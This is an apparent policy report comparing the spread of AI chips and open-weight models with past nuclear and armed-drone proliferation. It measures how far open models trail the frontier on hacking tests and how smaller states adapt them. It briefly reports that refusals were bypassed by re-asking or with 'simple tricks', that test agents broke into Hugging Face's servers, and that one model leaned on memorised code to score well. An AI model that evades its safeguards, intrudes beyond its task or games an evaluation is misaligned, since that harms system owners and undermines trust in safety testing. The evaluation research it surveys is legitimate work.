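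Pressure on host governments seems to have some effect. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. If Malaysia follows through, its government will have a count of the chips on its territory, which would make smuggling harder to hide.

Qatar will be a larger test because its deal includes two kinds of control. If a customer broke the terms, the American operators could cut off its access to their 200,000 chips the same day. Washington could refuse QAI further shipments, but the chips already delivered would keep running.

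## Earlier cases: nuclear technology and armed drones

The United States has previously supplied technology that it could not take back. It gave Iran civilian nuclear help from 1957 until the 1979 revolution, one of the cases in Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance*, and the research reactor it supplied stayed in Tehran under a government hostile to Washington. Political scientists have studied the spread of nuclear technology and armed drones in enough detail to ask whether great-power rivalry sped it up and what eventually slowed it.

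### Atoms for Peace

At first both superpowers tried to keep nuclear technology to themselves. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted work even with Britain and Canada, America's partners in building the wartime bomb, and the Soviet Union discouraged nuclear development among its Eastern European allies. President Eisenhower changed course in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to a new international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation.

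Competition with Moscow was much of the motive for Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, according to Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*. Eisenhower's adviser C.D. Jackson wanted a "direct challenge to the Soviets' near monopoly of 'peace' propaganda". Aides suggested setting the American gift of uranium at an amount the Soviets would find difficult to match. In 1955 Eisenhower approved a policy paper predicting that Moscow would use atomic energy to win over "the uncommitted areas of the world". Dozens of new states were gaining independence at the time.

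The United States loosened its secrecy rules with a new Atomic Energy Act in August 1954, and by February 1956 officials had reviewed 25,000 technical reports and completely declassified about a third of them. At a conference in Geneva in August 1955, the Americans displayed a working reactor that qualified visitors could operate. About 50,000 people saw it, and Switzerland bought it for $180,000. By 1961 the United States had signed 39 agreements to help other countries with research reactors. It typically supplied designs and up to 6 kilograms of uranium at a time, enriched to 20 per cent. The Soviet Union launched a similar programme, the Peaceful Atom.

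Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, explain this by the superpowers' competition for the loyalty of weaker states. They identify three mechanisms:

1. *Competitive shaming.* One power damages the other's standing among its own followers. Soviet shaming pushed Washington into Atoms for Peace.
2. *Outbidding.* The other power makes a bigger offer, as Moscow tried to do with its own sharing programme.
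3. *Cooperation between the two blocs.* Both powers came to see that sharing put their dominance over weaker states at risk, so together they created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to place safeguards on nuclear aid.

Colgan and Miller support this with a case study, which they present as a test of the argument's plausibility. The case study can show that the leaders acted as the argument implies, but not how much nuclear technology would have spread without the rivalry.

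Much nuclear technology would probably have spread even without US–Soviet rivalry. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) traced the suppliers of every research reactor, nuclear power plant, and enrichment or reprocessing plant. Enrichment and reprocessing plants matter most because they make the uranium or plutonium for a bomb. She found that Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden had the skills to build reactors early in the Cold War and few qualms about selling them. She argues that Washington and Moscow began supplying reactors partly to influence a market that these countries were already creating.

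India used both kinds of competition. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of its nuclear programme, visited Moscow just as the Americans were arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials would not tell the Americans whether they had made a deal, and later volunteered details of what the Soviets could offer. British officials, who had worried since 1951 about running "a bad third to the French and the Americans", gave India the designs for its first research reactor. Canada and the United States supplied a larger one, CIRUS. American firms built India's first nuclear power stations, and American technology helped it build a plant for extracting plutonium. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from CIRUS.

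Gheorghe attributes India's interest in a bomb mainly to China's 1964 test, but nuclear imports gave India the means to build one. Those imports resulted from both superpower rivalry and ordinary commercial competition among American allies. A truce between Washington and Moscow would not have stopped Britain and France from bidding for Indian contracts, although it might have let the superpowers restrain them sooner.

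### What the recipients did with it

Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that suppliers acted mostly for strategic reasons. They wanted to strengthen allies, befriend their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies, support other democracies. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) also found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to get them. This was true even of training scientists and supplying research reactors, which many officials had regarded as harmless.

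Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, studied the narrower category of "sensitive" assistance, defined in a Wilson Center summary of his work as state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material or the plants that make it. He found that these transfers strongly influence which countries build a bomb. The more powerful a state is compared with the recipient, the less likely it is to provide them, because a nuclear-armed neighbour or client limits what a powerful state can do with its conventional forces. States are more willing to help when the recipient will constrain an enemy. France, for example, gave Israel sensitive help from 1959 to 1965, when both regarded Nasser's Egypt as an adversary, and Israel had probably built its first weapon by 1967.

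Kroenig's result suggests that superpower rivalry explains only part of how nuclear technology spread. The rivalry spread reactors and training widely, but some of the most dangerous help came from middle-ranking powers that Washington could not stop, such as France. The main exception was Soviet aid to China in the 1950s, which Moscow came to regret.

Miller, Colgan's co-author, also challenges Fuhrmann's finding in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Miller concludes from the historical record that the link between nuclear energy and weapons is weaker than a US nuclear regulator suggested in the 1970s, in warning that nuclear energy offers the "quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". An energy programme does make a country more able to build a bomb, but it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the country more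 to lose from sanctions. The two findings are compatible if help makes bombs easier to build while dependence on suppliers makes them riskier to pursue. Governments already interested in a bomb also have more reason to ask for reactors, so some of the correlation Fuhrmann found may run the other way.

### How the rivals came to cooperate

The IAEA had little power at first. Moscow and its Eastern European allies refused to open their facilities to inspectors. Several other states seemed unwilling to accept the agency's safeguards, according to a progress report in the U.S. State Department's published records. India rejected the safeguards, which it saw as a way for countries with nuclear technology to hold back those without it.

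Nuclear tests by China and India helped change how the superpowers saw their interests. After China's test in October 1964, Moscow grew more worried about proliferation. By the late 1960s relations between the superpowers had improved, and both could see that their separate efforts had failed. They backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. An informal committee of suppliers then worked out which exports were dangerous. India had refused to sign the treaty, and its 1974 test showed that a country could still get closer to a bomb by buying from foreign suppliers. At the time, France hoped to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea.

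In 1975 the superpowers set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group and pressured France and West Germany into joining. Under its January 1976 guidelines, members were to refrain from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none. They could still sell reactors under inspection, because a reactor alone cannot produce the material for a bomb.

South Korea was an early target of US pressure. It began seeking the ability to build a nuclear bomb when the United States started reducing its troops in Asia, and it wanted heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. Washington persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. The United States also threatened to end nuclear trade with Seoul and cut off funding for reactors it had already sold. Seoul began to back down in January 1976 and had abandoned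 the effort by 1981.

Of the ten countries that had built nuclear weapons by 2014, seven did so by 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and North Korea later. Gheorghe argues that proliferation slowed because the superpowers' rivalry eased, which let them form a suppliers' cartel. Ten countries is a small sample, and the slowdown may only reflect that the most determined and capable countries built weapons first. But South Korea is harder to explain that way, because it had the motive and the money, and the cartel's members refused to sell it the technology.

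The early 1980s complicate Gheorghe's account. US–Soviet relations deteriorated badly after the invasion of Afghanistan, yet Mark Hibbs, whom she quotes, found that the two governments kept running the suppliers' group together without interruption. An easing of tension may therefore matter more for starting such an arrangement than for keeping it. Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* shows that some cooperation happened even without such an easing. Washington shared basic nuclear safety and security technologies with Moscow between 1961 and 1963, a period that includes the Cuban missile crisis, but withheld more complex ones from China and Pakistan in the 1990s. Ding concludes that the features of a technology help determine whether rivals can share it.

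### Armed drones

In 1987, the United States and six allies formed the Missile Technology Control Regime to limit exports of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Members also agreed to refuse nearly all sales of unmanned aircraft able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. This rule covered large armed drones, and Washington sold them to only a few close allies, such as Britain.

China never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, which restricts exports of missiles and large drones. Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates tried and failed to get armed drones from the United States, then bought Chinese ones. *Kill Empowerment*, published by E-International Relations, argues that the regime helped China enter the market, using Nigeria as its example of a buyer. The United States also turned down Turkey, which built its own drones and exported them to Azerbaijan,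 among other countries.

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, tracked which countries sought and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely to obtain them, which the researchers attribute to China's entry into the export market. The timing fits that explanation, but the Arab uprisings and the rise of Islamic State in the same years also gave several authoritarian governments new reasons to want drones. The researchers considered security threats such as terrorism and found that these were not the only cause.

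*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020) describes how Nigeria used armed drones against Boko Haram, Iraq used them against Islamic State, and Saudi Arabia and the Emirates used them in deadly attacks in Yemen and Libya. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann had argued earlier, in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, that drones would rarely win wars between states because air defences can shoot them down, but that governments would keep using them against terrorists and domestic opponents. Azerbaijan's success against Armenia in 2020 suggests that they underestimated how effective drones are against weak air defences, but they were right that governments would keep using them against terrorists and domestic opponents.

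Washington's restraint came from its missile rules and had little to do with fear of China, and Beijing may have sold drones mainly for money. The rivalry shows more clearly in what the United States did next, when the Chinese sales that its restraint had made room for became a reason to loosen its rules. In 2017 the Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation* urged the new Trump administration to loosen its export limits and treat drones more like ordinary aircraft. It counted more than 30 countries that had armed drones or were developing them, and called further spread inevitable. In July 2020 the administration announced that it would apply the Missile Technology Control Regime's less strict rules to large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, which covered its main armed models. An article in E-International Relations predicted that revising the regime would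 bring still more drones into the market.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI chips and published model weights resemble these technologies to very different degrees.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Armed drones | AI chips | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | Reactors, uranium, training | Aircraft, munitions, training | Hardware | A file anyone can copy |
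| Suppliers | A handful of countries at first, more by the 1970s | A few countries, then China and Turkey as well | Mostly American designers | Companies in several countries, the strongest mostly Chinese |
| Who approves a transfer | Governments | Governments | Governments, for the best chips | Usually the developer alone |
| What inspectors can check | Amounts of uranium and plutonium, and the plants that handle them | Very little, though strikes are often visible | The number and location of chips | Nothing on a private machine |
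| What the supplier can undo | Future fuel, parts and finance | Future munitions and parts | Future chips, repairs and updates | Nothing |

Physical material can be rationed. The 6 kilograms of uranium in a typical American research agreement contained 1.2 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. A supplier could therefore give a country a useful amount, keep count of it, and stay well below what a bomb requires. Chip caps work the same way for a government that wants to train its own large model, but rationing does not work for model weights, because one downloaded copy can serve a whole country.

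Suppliers are also harder to organise when the product is a computer file. The Nuclear Suppliers Group never included everyone, and Pakistani enrichment technology reached Iran and North Korea. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the scientist A.Q. Khan helped spread sensitive material and technology to those two countries and Libya between 1987 and 2002. But Khan had to supply customers one at a time, with equipment that someone had to make and ship. A company that publishes a strong AI model supplies every country at once, so an agreement among most developers would accomplish much less than the Nuclear Suppliers Group did.

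Gheorghe treats each country as one actor when counting nuclear suppliers because companies needed government approval to export. But Vitro International, an American company, helped design India's plutonium plant, apparently without needing a licence. Developers normally publish open-weight models without a licence, and China's draft rules would grant a licence automatically. Governments could require real approval, and the nuclear record suggests that companies would comply if their governments insisted. Governments would have to insist before publication, because a threat like the one the Americans made to South Korea would come too late once a model was public.

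Miller's finding about exposure carries over to exports that leave the buyer dependent on a supplier, such as rented models. Supporters of nuclear exports also argue that sales bring influence. Brennan (2025), in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership*, argues that the United States is losing its ability to steer non-proliferation rules as its market share falls. South Korea is good evidence for that view, but India is evidence against it because American sales there gave the United States little control. In both cases, the supplier's influence did not come through technology that the buyer could copy.

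The political mechanisms that Colgan and Miller describe apply more easily to AI, because they depend on competition for followers and not on the properties of uranium. When China's Foreign Ministry condemned "technological blockades" before the 2026 Shanghai conference, it used much the same tactic as the Soviet campaign that preceded Atoms for Peace, and Washington was already offering its own AI packages abroad. Buyers can again play the two sides against each other. The drone case suggests that limits such as the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule may fail, but because China is short of advanced chips, American restraint alone can accomplish more with chips than it did with drones.

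The superpowers' change of position is the least certain guide to AI. Both disliked the idea of client states with nuclear weapons, and each could press the suppliers in its own bloc. Washington and Beijing may reach a similar view of dangerous AI abilities, but open-weight models currently bring China influence abroad, and neither government controls developers such as Mistral. Only states built nuclear weapons, so this research offers little guidance on criminals or terrorists who can download a model. The Cold War controls also took more than 22 years to develop, from Eisenhower's speech to the suppliers' first guidelines, whereas Moonshot went from defending closed models to publishing one of the strongest open models in less than a year and a half.

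## How soon others can run what the leaders have

How long governments have to act before a dangerous ability becomes public depends mostly on the *lag*, the time between a frontier model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. The argument's second premise is that the race gives third parties dangerous abilities earlier. Whether that is true depends on the lag and on how fast the frontier moves. Several teams measured the lag in 2026, most thoroughly for hacking.

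### Hacking tests up to July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public estimate in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed ones. AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking encryption. It sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need:

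- 18 suit a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security;
- 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field;
- 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years;
- 8 suit an expert with more than ten years.

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well overall and in all four bands as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

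AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 found a longer lag of 6 to 10 months. An American result fits that range. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on two hacking benchmarks. Kimi scored 50.5 and 40.0, against 66.7 and 46.9 for Anthropic's Opus 4, which was more than five months older.

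AISI's other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must do the rest alone, using at most 100 million tokens. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. It got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model that was already seven months old.

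AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months is based on GLM-5.2's results on the two kinds of test. AISI gives less weight to the simulated network because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model that stalls there lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark interprets the larger gap on long attacks as a sign that open models can look strong but generalise less well. If so, narrow tasks make the lag look shorter than it is.

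The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though V4-Pro would usually get less far. AISI used the developers' list prices but did not run the open models on the developers' own services, so actual costs may differ.

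Safeguards made V4-Pro refuse a few tasks, mostly ones that involved taking a program apart to see how it works, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

AISI notes that it did not tune the open models for hacking, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly. It adds that the lag it found does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Those jumps were among the largest AISI had seen.

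### The American and joint assessments

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then looks for the older American model whose θ is closest to the new model's. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months, which agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks. Its overall ability matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months.

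Z.ai's own account implies a much shorter lag. It placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which would put it two months behind at most. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 came within 6 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on a well-known public test of software engineering but trailed it by 36 points on CAISI's own private test. Differences in difficulty may explain part of that gap, but developers can also train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which they cannot do with a test they have never seen.

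In July the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. CAISI (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the other nine averaged about step 15. The best closed models had completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten.

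K3 did worse on ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome. In 41 tasks, it produced no full exploits, the most serious outcome, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The leading American models produced 20 on average. CAISI based K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, so it gives that score a wider margin of error than other models' scores. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

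### Later tests

An open-weight model that could write full exploits arrived within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

Anthropic's researchers then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 wrote full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). This is probably the finding that the House report credited to an unnamed American developer. The researchers' paper, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), adds that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64 and 100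 per cent of the time. Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains when people worry about open ones, but CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

GLM-5.3 had caught up with April's leading model, but by then the leaders had better models. It wrote full exploits in about 12 per cent of its attempts. The best American models had done so on nearly half the tasks in July, though the two tests may have used different settings.

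Published estimates of GLM-5.3's lag roughly agree if Z.ai published the weights in late August as planned. Anthropic's comparison implies about five months or a little less. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at 6 to 7 months, using an index of hacking tests that Epoch AI compiles. But Epoch was counting back from October, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*, so its result gives a lag of four to five months in late August. The lag at publication matters for the second premise because third parties get an ability on the day the weights come out.

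High scores on security tests also may not carry over to real software. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had reported that K3 was the first open-weight model to succeed on the same suite, but K3 found no verified flaw in real software. In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Such a score may overstate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar code. Closed models also use remembered code, so memory probably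 distorts the measured lag between open and closed models less than it distorts the scores.

A test by Epoch came closer to practical use. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies the fix can work out the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this for six recent Firefox releases and built a working attack on each for about $1,000. The model worked without human help, offline and in a closed test environment. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) acknowledge in *The Epoch Brief* that the same approach failed on Chrome.

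On 1 December AISI reported results on "Zero Energy", a hardened network that it had spent five months building. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would bring an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. This estimate simply adds the lag to the release date, and AISI's warning about sudden jumps applies to it.

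### The lag in general ability

Measured across many subjects, open models trail by a similar amount. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months on Epoch's general index from January to May 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch found in October 2025. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated the lag at 4.4 months using data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief described its report as partly advocacy, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

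The average lag hides wide variation between models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a public closed model first reached a given score on a general index to when the weights of an open model with the same score came out. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, K3 95 days, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, 175 days. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 more days had passed.

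### What the measurements leave out

These lags are measured to the day a model's files are published online, but few people have the hardware to run a model as large as K3. The vLLM project, which makes software for running models, calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips for K3, and Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more chips. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of a general index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Someone with one chip is therefore much more than four months behind. People without the hardware can rent it, as CAISI did to run GLM-5.2.

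Most of the tests also measure what a model does alone once an expert has set it up. In "The Last Ones", the model starts inside the network with a clear goal, whereas a real attacker would first have to choose a victim and get in. Neither AISI's open-weight study nor its December one measured how much the models help a person. Anthropic's researchers came closest. One of their attacks took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of work by a smaller version of GLM-5.3 and $20.40 in fees, but the people involved presumably knew what to ask for. A novice might need far longer or never succeed.

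The simulated networks had no active defenders. "The Last Ones" had no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders included a path to the end. "Zero Energy" had automated protection on its machines, but no human or AI responded to intrusions. The models might have failed against a competent security team, but the test conditions seem closer to those at a small firm without one.

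The results do not carry over to biology either. AISI writes that its tests support no conclusions about other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Separate tests measure how much AI helps people with laboratory work.

### How much earlier the race makes an ability available

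An open-weight model can match an ability only after the frontier has reached it, so two quantities determine the date. If the frontier reaches the ability in month F and the lag is L months, third parties have it in month

T = F + L

A race may lower F by making the leading companies reach the ability sooner, and it may lower L by making followers publish sooner. Others would then get the ability earlier by the sum of the two reductions.

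The table gives an invented example. Without a race, frontier models reach a certain level of hacking ability in month 24, and open models match it 10 months later. With a race, frontier models reach it in month 18, and open models match it 5 months later. The middle rows change one quantity at a time.

| Case (invented numbers) | Frontier gets there | Lag | Third parties have it | Brought forward | Defenders' preparation time |
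|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | Month 24 | 10 months | Month 34 | – | 10 months |
| Faster frontier only | Month 18 | 10 months | Month 28 | 6 months | 10 months |
| Shorter lag only | Month 24 | 5 months | Month 29 | 5 months | 5 months |
| Both | Month 18 | 5 months | Month 23 | 11 months | 5 months |

So the race brings the ability forward by 11 months, 6 from the faster frontier and 5 from the shorter lag. In reality, a race that mainly speeds up the leaders could bring an ability forward but lengthen the lag, because a sudden jump at the frontier lengthens the lag until the followers catch up.

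*Preparation time* is the time between the day defenders can use a closed model with the ability and the day attackers can use an open one. It equals T minus F, which is the lag, L. Faster frontier progress moves both dates earlier by the same amount, so defenders who begin work when the closed model appears have just as long to prepare. Defenders working to a fixed date lose all 11 months.

Defenders also get this time only if they can use the closed model, and those who get access d months after it appears have L − d months to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to chosen defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Everyone else depends on the resulting fixes, but Epoch's Firefox test showed that an open model can turn a published fix into an attack before users receive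 the update.

A model's safeguards can block defenders even when they have access to it. After AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their filters mistook the work for hacking and blocked it. It used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, of SaferAI, replying that this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put an open model to work the same day and most hospitals do not.

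### Does the race explain the lag?

A measured lag does not show what caused it. Open developers may be close behind because the two countries are racing, but also because they distil closed models, read published research, or compete with one another for customers. Companies' choices about when to release models also change the lag without changing anyone's abilities. Z.ai, for example, lengthened its own lag by two weeks in August. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies kept their best models private for longer, the lag he measures would shrink even if open developers were no faster.

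His data give the race explanation mixed support. Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, came within 71 days of the frontier in 2024, before Chinese open models were famous, so a short lag does not require a Chinese developer. But on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the frontier and the best American one 177 days. Without the Chinese models, the best open model available to third parties that day would have been about three months further behind. That difference is roughly what Chinese publishing added at that moment. The race's effect could be smaller, because Chinese firms might publish without a race, or larger, because Amazon might not have published Ergo without Chinese competition.

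AISI's estimate of the lag for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch's estimate of the lag for general ability rose slightly, from three months to four. If open developers had simply become better at copying everything, both lags should have fallen, though the comparison is loose because the two organisations use different methods.

Better evidence would need a change that affects publishing and little else, which China's draft export controls could provide. If Beijing ended automatic licensing of large open models, researchers could compare the lag before and after, and see whether American or French developers filled the gap. Internal records would also help by showing when a company finished a model, when it published it and why it chose that date. To judge how Chinese competition affects the speed of the frontier, researchers would need to know what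 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have spent without it, which the companies themselves may not know. Researchers could more easily check whether those companies bring releases forward in the weeks after a strong Chinese model appears.

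## Smaller states: what they gain and how they could misuse it

When advanced models spread beyond the US and China within a few months, they do harm only if someone there misuses them. Governments are better placed to do that than any gang because they have budgets, trained staff and legal power over the people they might hurt. They also have a lot to gain from these models, and several have already paid to adapt published ones to their own languages.

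### National models on foreign weights

In March 2026, the Japanese online-shopping company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, a model with about 700 billion parameters that specialises in Japanese. Rakuten (2026) announced that GENIAC, a government programme for home-grown AI, had paid part of the training cost, and credited "the open source community" without naming anyone. People who inspected the model's configuration files found references to DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A compressed copy on Hugging Face, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, has V3's architecture and the same number of weights, 671 billion. These matches do not prove that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights, but training a model of that size from scratch would have been an unusual way to get a model with better Japanese.

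The same programme supported Abeja, a Japanese start-up that wanted models small enough for companies to run cheaply. NEDO, the Japanese agency that helps run GENIAC, lists three Abeja models with Alibaba's Qwen or QwQ in their names. The reasoning model scored 8.669 on a Japanese conversation test, above its target of 8.278. Takuya Watanabe of METI, Japan's economy and industry ministry, has said that the country must not remain merely a "user" of generative AI. Adapting a Chinese model is a modest step beyond using one, but it trains Japanese engineers.

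Singapore's state-funded SEA-LION models serve a region whose languages large developers tend to neglect. In November 2025 AI Singapore, the national programme behind them, switched from Meta's models to Alibaba's, as TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported. Alibaba added 100 billion tokens of South-East Asian text to the training, while AI Singapore supplied regional data and ran the tests. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* claims that the resulting model runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. A later version, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, covers Burmese, Indonesian, Filipino, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese and fits on one H100 chip. Its sample program for developers opens with a Malay speaker looking for a four-room flat under $500,000.

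No supplier can switch off the copies in Tokyo and Singapore, but new versions must still come from a supplier. Homeland Security Newswire warns that WAICO could ration China's models as well as spread them. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, likewise expect the winner of the contest to gain leverage over countries that come to depend on it.

Singapore's experience suggests that this leverage is weak as long as several developers publish their models. AI Singapore replaced Meta's model with Alibaba's and kept its own data and tests. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes another version of SEA-LION v4 that uses Google's Gemma 3. Chinese publishing therefore gave Singapore a better starting point than the American model it would otherwise have used.

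AI Singapore warns that its v4.5 model "has not been aligned for safety" and that nobody tested it against users trying to trick it. The licence lets anyone download and change the model, so a project with good public aims has made Singapore a supplier of AI too. Singapore cannot choose who uses the model, and those users could include its neighbours' police forces.

### Repression

The best data on exported AI and repression cover surveillance. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, examined 176 countries and found that at least 75 were using AI for surveillance, through face recognition, "smart policing" or city-wide monitoring systems. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. The technology was in use in 51 per cent of advanced democracies but only 37 per cent of closed autocracies, a gap that may reflect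 wealth more than politics. Feldstein counted any use of the technology, so his totals treat an airport gate in Germany the same as a system for tracking dissidents.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) covers 1,636 deals that brought AI to 136 countries between 2008 and 2021. Chinese firms made 250 of these deals and American firms 215. The gap was wider in face recognition, at 201 to 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China. The economists found no such pattern in what they bought from the United States, or in their purchases of other advanced technology from China. These countries' purchases of Chinese surveillance AI rose in years of domestic unrest and coincided with weakening institutions.

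A government that is already cracking down will want cameras, so the decline may have caused the imports rather than the other way around. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the same four economists, provides stronger evidence on cause from inside China. It found that local governments bought more face-recognition technology after protests. Weather that usually brings crowds out then led to less unrest in the places that had bought more. Whether the technology works as well abroad depends on the police who use it.

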